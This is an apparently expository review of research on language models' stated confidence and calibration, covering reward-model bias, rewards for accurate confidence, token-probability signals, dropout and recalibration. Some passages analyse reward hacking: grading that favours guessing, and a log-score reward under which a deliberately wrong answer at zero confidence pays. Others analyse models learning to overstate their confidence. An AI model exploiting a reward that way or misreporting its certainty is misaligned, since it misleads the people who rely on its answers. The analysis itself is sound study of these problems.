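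Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from SimpleQA. Mean confidence fell from 87 percent with the ordinary prompt to 25 percent without answers, and they report that the ECE fell from 0.56 to 0.06. The 0.06 cannot be right, because accuracy was 36 percent and the ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, which is 0.11. An ECE of 0.11 or somewhat more would still be a large improvement.

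These results fit the idea that seeing its own answer inflates a model's confidence. But without the answer, the model also loses whatever it could have learned by trying the question, so it may fall back on a more moderate estimate. Asking beforehand doesn't always prevent overconfidence, either. The model in the study by Khaitan and colleagues gave its probabilities before its main attempt at each conjecture and was still overconfident by 51 points. An estimate for ten questions also doesn't show which answers are wrong.

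### Evidence that tuned models state better confidence

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the stated confidence of tuned models was usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities, which seems to contradict the case against tuning. Most commercial models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from agreement among ten repeated answers, given without written working.

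The three question sets were TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the ECE for agreement first, then for stated confidence.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
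| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The differences on SciQ and TruthfulQA were often small, and stated confidence still had a large ECE on both. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped much more on SciQ, lowering GPT-4's ECE from 0.201 to 0.056.

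Better calibration did not always bring better discrimination. Tian and colleagues progressively dropped a model's least confident answers and measured the accuracy of the rest. By this measure, stated confidence was worse than agreement for Claude 1 and Llama 2 on both TriviaQA and SciQ.

The timing of the request also mattered. When GPT-3.5 gave its answer first and its confidence in a second turn, its ECE was 0.131 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.140 for agreement, and 0.340 on SciQ, worse than agreement. This fits the idea that an answer already in the conversation inflates confidence. However, Zeng and colleagues found that asking for confidence in a second turn greatly reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 models on competition problems.

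The findings of Tian and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned models using the same measure of confidence, while Tian and colleagues mostly compared different measures within tuned models. Tuning can distort a model's probabilities so much that the confidence it states, even when too high, is closer to its accuracy than those probabilities are. Tian and colleagues also found that the chat version of Llama 2 70B had worse-calibrated token probabilities than the base version.

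They left open whether their result holds for arithmetic. Xiong and colleagues' results on GSM8K suggest it may not, since agreement among GPT-3.5's worked solutions was usually better calibrated than its stated confidence.

The result may not extend to smaller models either. Kim and Kang used the same confidence prompt with their five open models and found an average ECE of 0.43 for stated confidence and 0.31 for token probabilities. They also showed that either measure can have the higher AUROC, depending on the text that precedes the answer when researchers compute its token probability. After the bare question, the mean token probability was 15 percent and its AUROC was 0.57, below the 0.70 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had produced the answer, the mean was 73 percent and the AUROC was 0.76. The answers and the stated confidence were identical in both cases.

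## Reward training as an explanation

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could not separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of the reinforcement learning that usually follows it. The scores that guide this later training come either from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check of the final answer, and the two kinds of score could affect stated confidence quite differently.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

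People cannot rate every response during training, so developers first train a *reward model* to predict their choices. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people chose and one that they rejected. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $R$ the score, while $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate responses often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, a reward model can lower its loss by giving confident wording a higher score.

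Suppose a reward model gives the wrong pencil answer, 28, a score of 2.0 when "98 percent" follows it and 1.5 when "40 percent" does. Reinforcement learning will then make the language model more likely to state 98 percent. If right answers also score higher when stated with high confidence, the model learns to state high confidence whether or not it is right.

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models have this bias. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, and added a line to each response with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident one higher, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the response. The test does not show where the bias came from. Preference data rarely include requests for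 a numerical confidence, so the reward models must have generalized from something else, perhaps the tone of the replies.

The researchers then trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with a standard reward model. In one run, none of the 20,480 training prompts included a request for a confidence level. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model could also score the stated confidence levels.

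The table shows estimates of Llama's mean stated confidence when it answered without written working. Each estimate is the upper limit on mean confidence, which is accuracy plus ECE.

| Question set | Before reinforcement learning | No requests for confidence | With requests for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| Professional knowledge | 91% | 91% | 100% |
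| TruthfulQA | 87% | 89% | 99% |

Both runs used the same reward model, so the jump in the last column is good evidence that a preference reward can raise stated confidence when applied directly to that number. On GSM8K, however, stated confidence had almost no room to rise, because before any reinforcement learning Llama already stated about 98 percent confidence while getting 12 percent of the problems right.

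Preference training therefore cannot have directly caused this model's overconfidence on word problems. It could have caused it indirectly if the instruction-tuning examples included replies from older chat models that had been through preference training.

Leng and colleagues write that standard preference training made calibration worse, but Llama's calibration mostly improved in their own results. Its expected calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons, which covered six question sets with and without written working. On GSM8K with written working, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent.

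They also tried two ways of removing the bias. In one, they trained the reward model further, so that it scored high confidence above low confidence after chosen responses and did the reverse after rejected ones. In the other, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the response without its confidence, $\Delta$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. At 90 percent confidence, a response that scores 1 point above the average gains 0.8 points, and one that scores 1 point below it loses 0.8.

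On GSM8K with written working, Llama's ECE was about 0.19 with the retrained reward model and 0.15 with the adjusted score, compared with 0.26 for the biased reward model. But the AUROC was only 0.55 and 0.56, respectively, so Llama's stated confidence fell without becoming much more useful for finding mistakes.

The adjusted score has a weakness that may matter here. It is linear in $s$, so the best policy is to state 100 percent when the response will probably beat the average and 0 percent otherwise. The score therefore doesn't reward a model for stating 70 percent when its answer has a 70 percent chance of being right.

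A version of the first method adapted to *direct preference optimization*, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, did better. On GSM8K with written working, it lowered Mistral's ECE from 0.42 to 0.19 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72.

### Rewards for a correct final answer

Developers often train reasoning models with a simpler reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the pencil problem, the answer 12 earns 1 whether the model states 60 or 99 percent confidence, and the answer 28 earns 0 in both cases. This reward therefore does not directly train the model to state its confidence accurately.

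It has no direct reason to state high confidence either. Suppose the model writes its working and answer $y$, then a confidence $q$, and the reward $R(y)$ depends only on the answer. Let $\pi_\theta(q \mid y)$ be the probability of each number, given the model's parameters $\theta$. In basic reinforcement learning, the average update that comes from the choice of number is

$$\sum_q \pi_\theta(q \mid y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q \mid y) = R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_q \pi_\theta(q \mid y) = 0$$

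because the probabilities always add up to 1. After a right answer, training reinforces whichever number the model happened to write, and over many samples these changes cancel out. Any systematic effect has to be indirect, through changes to the working and the answer that also alter how the model produces numbers.

Reward training may lead to overconfidence by encouraging models to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing over admitting ignorance. "I don't know" always scores 0, but every question has some response that would score 1. If there are finitely many possible responses, at least one must have more than a zero chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of "I don't know". For example, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05.

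The same grading is common in the tests that developers use to compare models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists several well-known tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MATH, a set of competition math problems.

If a model earns a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 for saying "I don't know", its best policy is to answer only when its chance of being right is greater than $r$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards for abstention on MATH. Moderate rewards considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

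These results concern whether a model answers and do not address the confidence it states. A model could guess every time, state 5 percent confidence in each guess, and lose no reward. Explaining overconfidence this way requires the further assumption that a model that learns not to hedge in its answers will also avoid stating low confidence. That is plausible, but the proof does not cover it.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation. They argue that rewarding only correct answers leads a model to put all its probability on a single correct solution, and that this certainty extends to similar problems that it gets wrong. But their proof shows only that such a model is one of many that earn the highest possible reward. A model that divided its probability among several correct solutions would earn as much. The argument also concerns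 token probabilities, so it too needs a further step to explain the confidence a model states as a number.

### A reward for accurate confidence

A small change to the reward gives the model a direct reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence $q$ from the reward for a correct answer:

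$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Correctness only | Correctness minus squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 1 | 0.84 |
| Right | 99% | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong | 60% | 0 | −0.36 |
| Wrong | 99% | 0 | −0.98 |

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

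As with the loss that Li and colleagues used, the model does best by stating the true probability, $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If it has a 70 percent chance of being right and states 70 percent, its expected reward is 0.49.

This reward also favours discrimination between right and wrong answers. A model that gets 70 percent of its answers right and states 70 percent every time receives an average reward of 0.49. If it stated 100 percent for every right answer and 0 percent for every wrong one, it would average 0.70 with the same accuracy.

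Both parts of the formula are necessary. With the squared error alone, the honest model would score −0.21 on average for its answer at 70 percent confidence, but it could get the maximum score of 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0 percent confidence.

The choice of squared error also matters. Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic score, another common measure that favours true probabilities, can make wrong answers profitable because its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the squared error, the expected reward for an honest model would be

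$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer given with 0 percent confidence would earn more than an honest attempt with a 50 percent chance of being correct.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 problems with numerical answers from Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems. The model wrote its working, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then its confidence. The results below are averages across GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH and 1,000 Big-Math problems held out of training.

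| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| The same reward, after examples of uncertainty analysis | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy compared with the correctness-only reward, so its lower ECE must come from the change in stated confidence. Mean stated confidence fell from as high as 99 percent to at most 83 percent.

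Damani and colleagues trained the separate confidence model, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether each solution was right, and it did about as well. This approach requires running two large models, but the result shows that the correctness-only model's solutions contained useful evidence about its mistakes that its stated confidence did not reflect.

The method in the last row used 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had written the uncertainty analysis. These examples improved discrimination on mathematics, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8 percent, from 50.9 percent with the combined reward alone.

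Asking for the analysis reduced calibration error much less than changing the reward did. In another experiment, with models trained on HotpotQA, asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.03 with the analysis, and 0.09 even when the prompt told it to skip the analysis.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

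Ma and colleagues claim that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. They reason that a model's more confident solutions are also more often right, so although an overconfident model could lower its average confidence by making those solutions rarer, it would also become less accurate. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the change that most improves accuracy conflicts with the change that most improves calibration.

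The proof assumes that the accuracy confidence should match is fixed. That assumption doesn't hold for the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, which scores each stated confidence against whether that same answer was right. At 95 percent confidence, the squared error is 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.9025 for a wrong one, so for an overconfident model the calibration term widens the gap in reward between right and wrong answers.

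A different kind of interference is possible. For a given $q$, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by

$$\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - \bigl[-q^2\bigr] = 2q$$

With a correctness-only reward, a right answer always earns 1 more than a wrong one. The combined reward therefore gives the model a stronger incentive to be right when its stated confidence is above 50 percent and a weaker one when it is below. If the model states 10 percent, a right answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one. Training could then teach the model less about the hardest problems, even though the best final policy is still to give the answer most likely to be correct.

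To avoid any conflict, Ma and colleagues give the two parts of a response separate rewards. The working and answer get the usual 1 or 0, and this reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens in that part. A second reward changes only the tokens that state the confidence:

$$R_c = -\left|\,q - \tfrac{1}{2}(G + z)\,\right|$$

Here $G$ is the share of right answers among the model's eight attempts at the same problem. It indicates how hard the problem is for the model, while $z$ indicates whether this attempt succeeded.

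Expected squared error is lowest when the model states its true probability of being right, but this is not generally so for absolute error. Suppose the model solves a problem 70 percent of the time and cannot tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. The target confidence is then 85 percent after a right answer and 35 percent after a wrong one, and stating 85 percent gives the lowest expected absolute error. For a problem it solves 30 percent of the time, stating 15 percent does. Ma and colleagues' proof that their method gives accurate confidence assumes a score that is best when the model states the true probability, so the proof does not cover the reward they used.

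They tested the method on Qwen3-8B, an already tuned model, without its long reasoning mode. The table gives accuracy and then ECE for the 500 MATH problems and for AIME. "Tokens" means the confidence is the probability of the whole response.

| Training | Confidence | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | Tokens | 84.7% / 0.075 | 27.5% / 0.461 | 20.0% / 0.486 |
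| None beyond the original | Stated | 82.8% / 0.115 | 25.8% / 0.534 | 18.3% / 0.665 |
| Correctness only | Tokens | 90.4% / 0.054 | 42.5% / 0.370 | 29.2% / 0.469 |
| Correctness only | Stated | 88.0% / 0.105 | 40.0% / 0.515 | 28.3% / 0.593 |
| Correctness only | Separate predictor | 90.4% / 0.102 | 42.5% / 0.363 | 29.2% / 0.401 |
| Correctness adjusted for token confidence | Tokens | 88.6% / 0.057 | 38.3% / 0.337 | 27.5% / 0.457 |
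| Correctness minus squared error | Stated | 90.2% / 0.051 | 32.8% / 0.224 | 24.1% / 0.134 |
| Separate rewards | Stated | 90.2% / 0.049 | 41.6% / 0.188 | 28.3% / 0.130 |

AIME 2025 gives the cleanest comparison because the correctness-only model and the model with separate rewards both got 28.3 percent right when they stated their confidence. With separate rewards, the ECE was 0.130 instead of 0.593, and mean stated confidence was at most 41 percent instead of as much as 88 percent. The AUROC was 0.95 instead of 0.57, so stated confidence was also far better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

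The evidence that the combined reward harms accuracy is less clear. Over five sets of problems, the model trained only for correctness averaged 60.4 percent accuracy without a request for confidence and 57.4 percent with one, while the model trained with the combined reward averaged 56.5 percent. Most of the apparent loss of accuracy therefore comes from the request, which the correctness-only model had not seen in training.

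Given the same request, the model trained with the combined reward was more accurate than the correctness-only model on MATH and on two years of the AMC, but less accurate on both years of AIME, a harder contest than the AMC. One would expect this pattern if the reward weakened learning on problems where the model states low confidence. Neither team tested this explanation, and the training algorithm may have cancelled part of the effect by rescaling the rewards for each problem. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so the largest drop, 7 percentage points, amounts to about two problems.

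A version of Ma and colleagues' method that does not separate the rewards is a better test of interference. Its average accuracy was 57.3 percent, compared with 60.8 percent for the full method, and its ECE was 0.258, compared with 0.128. Separating the rewards seems to help in practice, even though the proof of a conflict does not apply to every combined reward.

### Stated confidence before and after correctness training

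Training a model to state its confidence accurately could reduce overconfidence whether it came from a correctness-only reward, imitation or instruction tuning. The success of such training therefore does not show that the correctness-only reward caused the overconfidence. To establish that, researchers would have to show that stated confidence became less accurate as they applied that reward.

Ma and colleagues report that reward training made their model more overconfident, but this was true of its token probabilities and not of its stated confidence. Their average measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities and fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Average ECE for stated confidence also fell, from 0.435 to 0.372. Accuracy rose from 46 to 57 percent. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean stated confidence rose less, from about 90 to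 95 percent.

Damani and colleagues' mathematics results show the same pattern. Correctness-only training raised accuracy by 17 points and lowered the ECE from 0.39 to 0.26, while the highest possible mean confidence rose by about 4 points. In both studies, though, stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53 in Ma and colleagues' averages and from 0.56 to 0.47 in Damani and colleagues'.

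The evidence that reward training harms calibration is stronger when accuracy stays the same. Damani and colleagues tested models they had trained on HotpotQA on six other datasets, including GSM8K and MATH. Training that rewarded only correctness barely changed accuracy, from 53.3 to 53.9 percent, but raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. The trained model's scores are consistent with stating 100 percent confidence every time.

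However, the researchers asked the two models for their confidence in different ways. They prompted the base model to think about its confidence. They did not mention confidence in the trained model's prompt, but added an unfinished sentence after its answer for it to complete with a number. When they asked the trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on the same six sets was 0.39, almost the same as the base model's. The difference in how they asked may therefore explain the whole increase.

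The base model's results are evidence against reward training as the origin of overconfidence. Qwen2.5-7B had no preference or correctness training before Damani and colleagues trained it. At that point, only 56 percent of its mathematics answers were right, but its accuracy and ECE are consistent with a mean stated confidence of about 95 percent.

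## Signs of error inside the model that the stated number leaves out

Damani and colleagues showed, using a separate confidence model, that a language model's solutions can contain signs of mistakes that its stated confidence does not reflect. When a model states 99 percent confidence in a wrong answer, there may therefore still be evidence against that answer in its token probabilities, its internal activity, or the answers it gives when asked again.

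### The probability of the final answer

Ma, Schell and colleagues computed the probability that five open models assigned to the tokens of their final answers. They used the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, 400 problems from GSM-Hard and 300 from SVAMP. GSM-Hard replaces some of the numbers in GSM8K problems with much larger ones, so the reasoning stays the same while the arithmetic gets harder. The models wrote out their working and then repeated the final answer after the marker `####`.

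Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 93.8 percent of the GSM8K problems and 70.1 percent of the GSM-Hard problems. The ECE of its answer-token probability was 0.062 on GSM8K and 0.298 on GSM-Hard. On each set, accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1, so the average probability was close to 100 percent. The Brier score on GSM-Hard was also 0.298, about what it would have been if every probability were 100 percent. The two Llama models and a distilled DeepSeek model solved between 26 and 35 percent of the GSM-Hard problems, but their accuracy and ECE still imply an average probability of about 96 to 98 percent.

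The reason is that a model computes the probability of its answer after it has written the working:

$$P(\text{working, answer} \mid \text{question}) = P(\text{working} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, working})$$

After writing out its working, the model only has to copy the result after the marker, so the probability of the answer given the working is close to 1. Any doubt about the method is reflected in the probability of the working itself. When the model answers without working, all of the uncertainty is in the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which may explain why base models were better calibrated on GSM8K when they answered this way.

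### Probabilities across the working

If the doubt is in the working, a measure that includes the working should pick up more of it. Ma and colleagues tried two averages over all $n$ tokens of the response, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$:

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{geometric mean} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

A single unlikely token lowers the geometric mean of the token probabilities more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. If nine tokens have probability 1 and a tenth has probability 0.2, the arithmetic mean is 0.92 and the geometric mean is 0.85.

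The table gives the ECE of these averages on GSM-Hard, together with two other measures that the next part explains.

| Model | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Response, arithmetic | Response, geometric | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.8% | 0.725 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
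| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.285 | 0.188 |

The arithmetic mean had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the answer tokens for every model on all three datasets. The geometric mean did too, except in two cases on SVAMP where its ECE was very slightly higher.

Some of this improvement occurs only because the average token probability happens to be close to the accuracy. The average does not estimate whether the answer is right, and it hardly changes with difficulty. For Llama 3.1 8B, the arithmetic mean was between 77 and 88 percent on GSM8K and at most 81 percent on GSM-Hard, although accuracy fell from 82 to 35 percent. The mean and the accuracy were both near 80 percent on GSM8K, which accounts for much of the model's low ECE of 0.053 there.

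The study does not report an AUROC, which would measure how well the averages separate right answers from wrong ones. It plots the running average for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The curves for right and wrong responses start together, then the average rises when the final answer is right and falls when it is wrong. The differences at any one token are small, so the pattern is visible only over a long stretch of text.

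The Brier scores allow a rough check for the other models. With mean confidence $\bar c$ and accuracy $a$,

$$\text{Brier} = (\bar c - a)^2 + a(1-a) + \text{Var}(c) - 2\,\text{Cov}(c, z)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first two terms are the score of a model that always gives the same number $\bar c$. A lower score is possible only if confidence tends to be higher for right answers.

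For Qwen3-4B on GSM-Hard, taking the ECE as the gap between confidence and accuracy, the first two terms add up to 0.298 for the answer tokens, the same as the reported score. For the geometric mean over the whole response, they add up to 0.275, while the reported score is 0.258. The geometric mean beats a constant for all five models, by 0.004 to 0.031. The working therefore contains signs of error, but they are weak on harder arithmetic.

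### Wrong answers that may be right

Some of the errors counted in these results may not be real mistakes, and a signal cannot detect a mistake that the model did not make. R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned to put its final answer in a box instead of after `####`, and Ma and colleagues think this mismatch is the main reason for its low accuracy. If so, the scoring program marked some correct solutions as wrong. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of internal signals on GSM8K and MATH, removes one source of doubtful errors by excluding 1,682 of 63,876 responses, such as those that broke off before the end.

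GSM-Hard's answer key is also open to doubt. Swapping in larger numbers can make a sensible problem impossible. If the teachers in the pencil problem handed out 4 million pencils instead of 96, the same calculation would give each classroom a fractional number of pencils, about minus 666,639. The prompt that Ma and colleagues print, for a GSM8K problem, requires an integer. If they also used it on GSM-Hard, a model that followed the instruction could not match a fractional answer. Errors in the original problems can survive too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K reappear in later benchmarks built from it, though its discussion of them does not name GSM-Hard.

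Faulty answer keys can explain only part of the measured overconfidence. Qwen3-8B matched the key on 81 percent of the problems, so at most 19 percent can have a key that no competent solver would match. Qwen3-4B missed 30 percent, so at least 11 of its 30 points of overconfidence are genuine. By the same reasoning, at least 43 of Llama 3.1 8B's 62 points are genuine.

### Verification and random noise

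P(True), which takes a second prompt, greatly improved calibration on GSM-Hard for the two Llama models but helped the other three very little. Qwen3-4B's ECE fell only from 0.298 to 0.285, so the model was almost as certain of its answers when asked to check them as when writing them.

Ma and colleagues also tried adding the true-or-false question to the end of the original conversation, which processes 88 percent fewer tokens. The ECE of this version was as low or lower in 10 of 15 cases. On GSM-Hard, however, it was clearly worse for both Llama models, at 0.465 instead of 0.333 for the 8B model and 0.481 instead of 0.251 for the 3B model. This version leaves the answer in the assistant's turn, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) was higher there for Llama 3.1 8B. That effect may have contributed to the worse results, but Ma and colleagues did not test for it.

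The last column of the table comes from *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network. The researchers kept the written response fixed, ran it through the model several times with different parts switched off, and looked at how much the predictions for the answer's tokens changed. For each token they computed

$$\text{BALD} = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_t\Bigr) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t)$$

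where $P_t$ is the prediction on pass $t$ and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of spread. Confidence is 1 minus this value, with a floor of zero, averaged over the answer's tokens. Suppose one pass gives "12" a probability of 0.99 and "28" a probability of 0.01, and another pass gives the reverse. Each prediction is almost certain, but their average is an even split, so BALD is about 0.64 (with natural logarithms) and the confidence is 0.36. Five passes are roughly enough for the value to settle.

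Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSM-Hard for every model. But changing the share of the network that is switched off raises or lowers the overall level of confidence. On a GSM8K tuning sample for Llama 3.1 8B, ECE was 0.159 with 10 percent switched off and 0.510 with 15 percent. The researchers chose the rate separately for each model and question set, using 100 labelled examples, and for four of the five models they chose a higher rate on GSM-Hard than on the easier sets.

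The Brier scores suggest that most of the gain came from lower average confidence. For four of the five models, using the model's overall accuracy on GSM-Hard as its confidence for every problem would have scored better than dropout did. The exception is Qwen3-8B, for which dropout scored 0.148, better than the 0.154 that the constant would have scored.

### Recalibration with labelled examples

A more direct way to correct the level is to collect some answers, mark them, and fit a rule that converts the model's confidence into a better number. This leaves the model unchanged. *Isotonic regression* fits a curve of accuracy against confidence that may take any shape as long as it never falls. *Platt scaling* fits just two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

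$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha \ell + \beta)}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Ma and colleagues used *temperature scaling* for answer tokens. This relative of Platt scaling divides the model's raw scores for all possible tokens by one number before turning them into probabilities. Dividing by more than 1 makes the model less certain, and the fitted values ranged from 1.67 to 4.48.

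Isotonic regression on the answer tokens reduced the GSM-Hard ECE from 0.622 to 0.064 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.298 to 0.077 for Qwen3-4B. The calibration sets were large, with 919 problems for GSM-Hard and 7,473 for GSM8K. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, 50 labelled examples were enough to improve calibration substantially on each dataset.

GSM-Hard needed fewer examples than the easier sets because a random sample from it contains more mistakes. At its measured accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B would get about 32 of 50 problems wrong on GSM-Hard and 9 of 50 on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B would get only about two of 50 wrong on GSM8K, which leaves very little to fit a curve to. The study suggests choosing a sample with more errors. The fit would then have to correct for that choice, or it would underestimate the model's accuracy.

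Recalibration cannot make a signal more informative, because both methods preserve the order of the confidence values, except that isotonic regression can turn different values into ties. For Qwen3-4B on GSM-Hard, the Brier score after isotonic regression was 0.217, slightly worse than the 0.210 that would come from stating 70 percent every time. The recalibrated values were about right on average but nearly useless for choosing between answers. Those for Llama 3.1 8B were a little more informative, with a score of 0.219 after temperature scaling, compared with 0.228 for a constant.

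The fitted rules also work poorly on a set or model other than the one they were fitted on. The table shows the ECE of answer-token probabilities in these cases. "Llama" is Llama 3.1 8B and "Qwen" is Qwen3-4B.

| Rule fitted on | Applied to | No recalibration | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSM-Hard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
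| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM-Hard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |

A recalibration rule fitted to easy problems lowers confidence too little on hard ones, and a rule fitted to hard problems usually lowers it too much on easy ones. The worst result, 0.824, equals Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, so the rule must have reduced Llama's confidence to almost zero on nearly every answer. Qwen's raw scores are probably so far apart that they need a large divisor, and the same divisor flattens Llama's scores until no token has much probability. Anyone who recalibrates a model on school problems would therefore have to do it again for a new model or harder questions.

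### Agreement among repeated solutions

In 2023, agreement among repeated answers separated GPT-3.5's right GSM8K answers from its wrong ones far better than stated confidence did. It also did better on newer models in the 2026 studies described earlier. In *Believe Your Model*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related use of repeated solutions, drawing 128 for each competition problem and comparing ways of choosing one final answer.

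Some of these methods use an internal measure of confidence. For the last part of a solution, which contains the answer, it takes the $k$ most probable candidates for each of the $N$ tokens and averages their negative log probabilities:

$$C = -\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

$C$ is high when the model strongly prefers one token, because the other candidates have tiny probabilities, whose negative logs are large. With two candidates, $C$ is 0.69 for an even split and 1.97 for a split of 98 to 2. It keeps growing as the top probability approaches 1, so 0.99 and 0.9999 are easier to tell apart by $C$ than by the probability itself.

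The table shows the percentage of problems with a correct final answer. HMMT is a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Method of choosing | DeepSeek-R1-8B, HMMT 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.1% | 80.4% | 62.1% | 77.0% |
| The same, weighted by $C$ | 69.7% | 80.8% | 62.2% | 77.1% |
| The same, after dropping the low-$C$ group | 82.5% | 83.9% | 64.8% | 79.2% |

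The most common of 128 answers was wrong on about 31 percent of the HMMT problems for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 38 percent for Qwen3-32B, so repetition does not remove all of a reasoning model's mistakes. Agreement may still have been low on those problems. If only 20 of the 128 solutions gave the most common answer, for example, that low share would have been a sign that the answer might be wrong. These error rates do not show how well the level of agreement predicts whether the most common answer is right.

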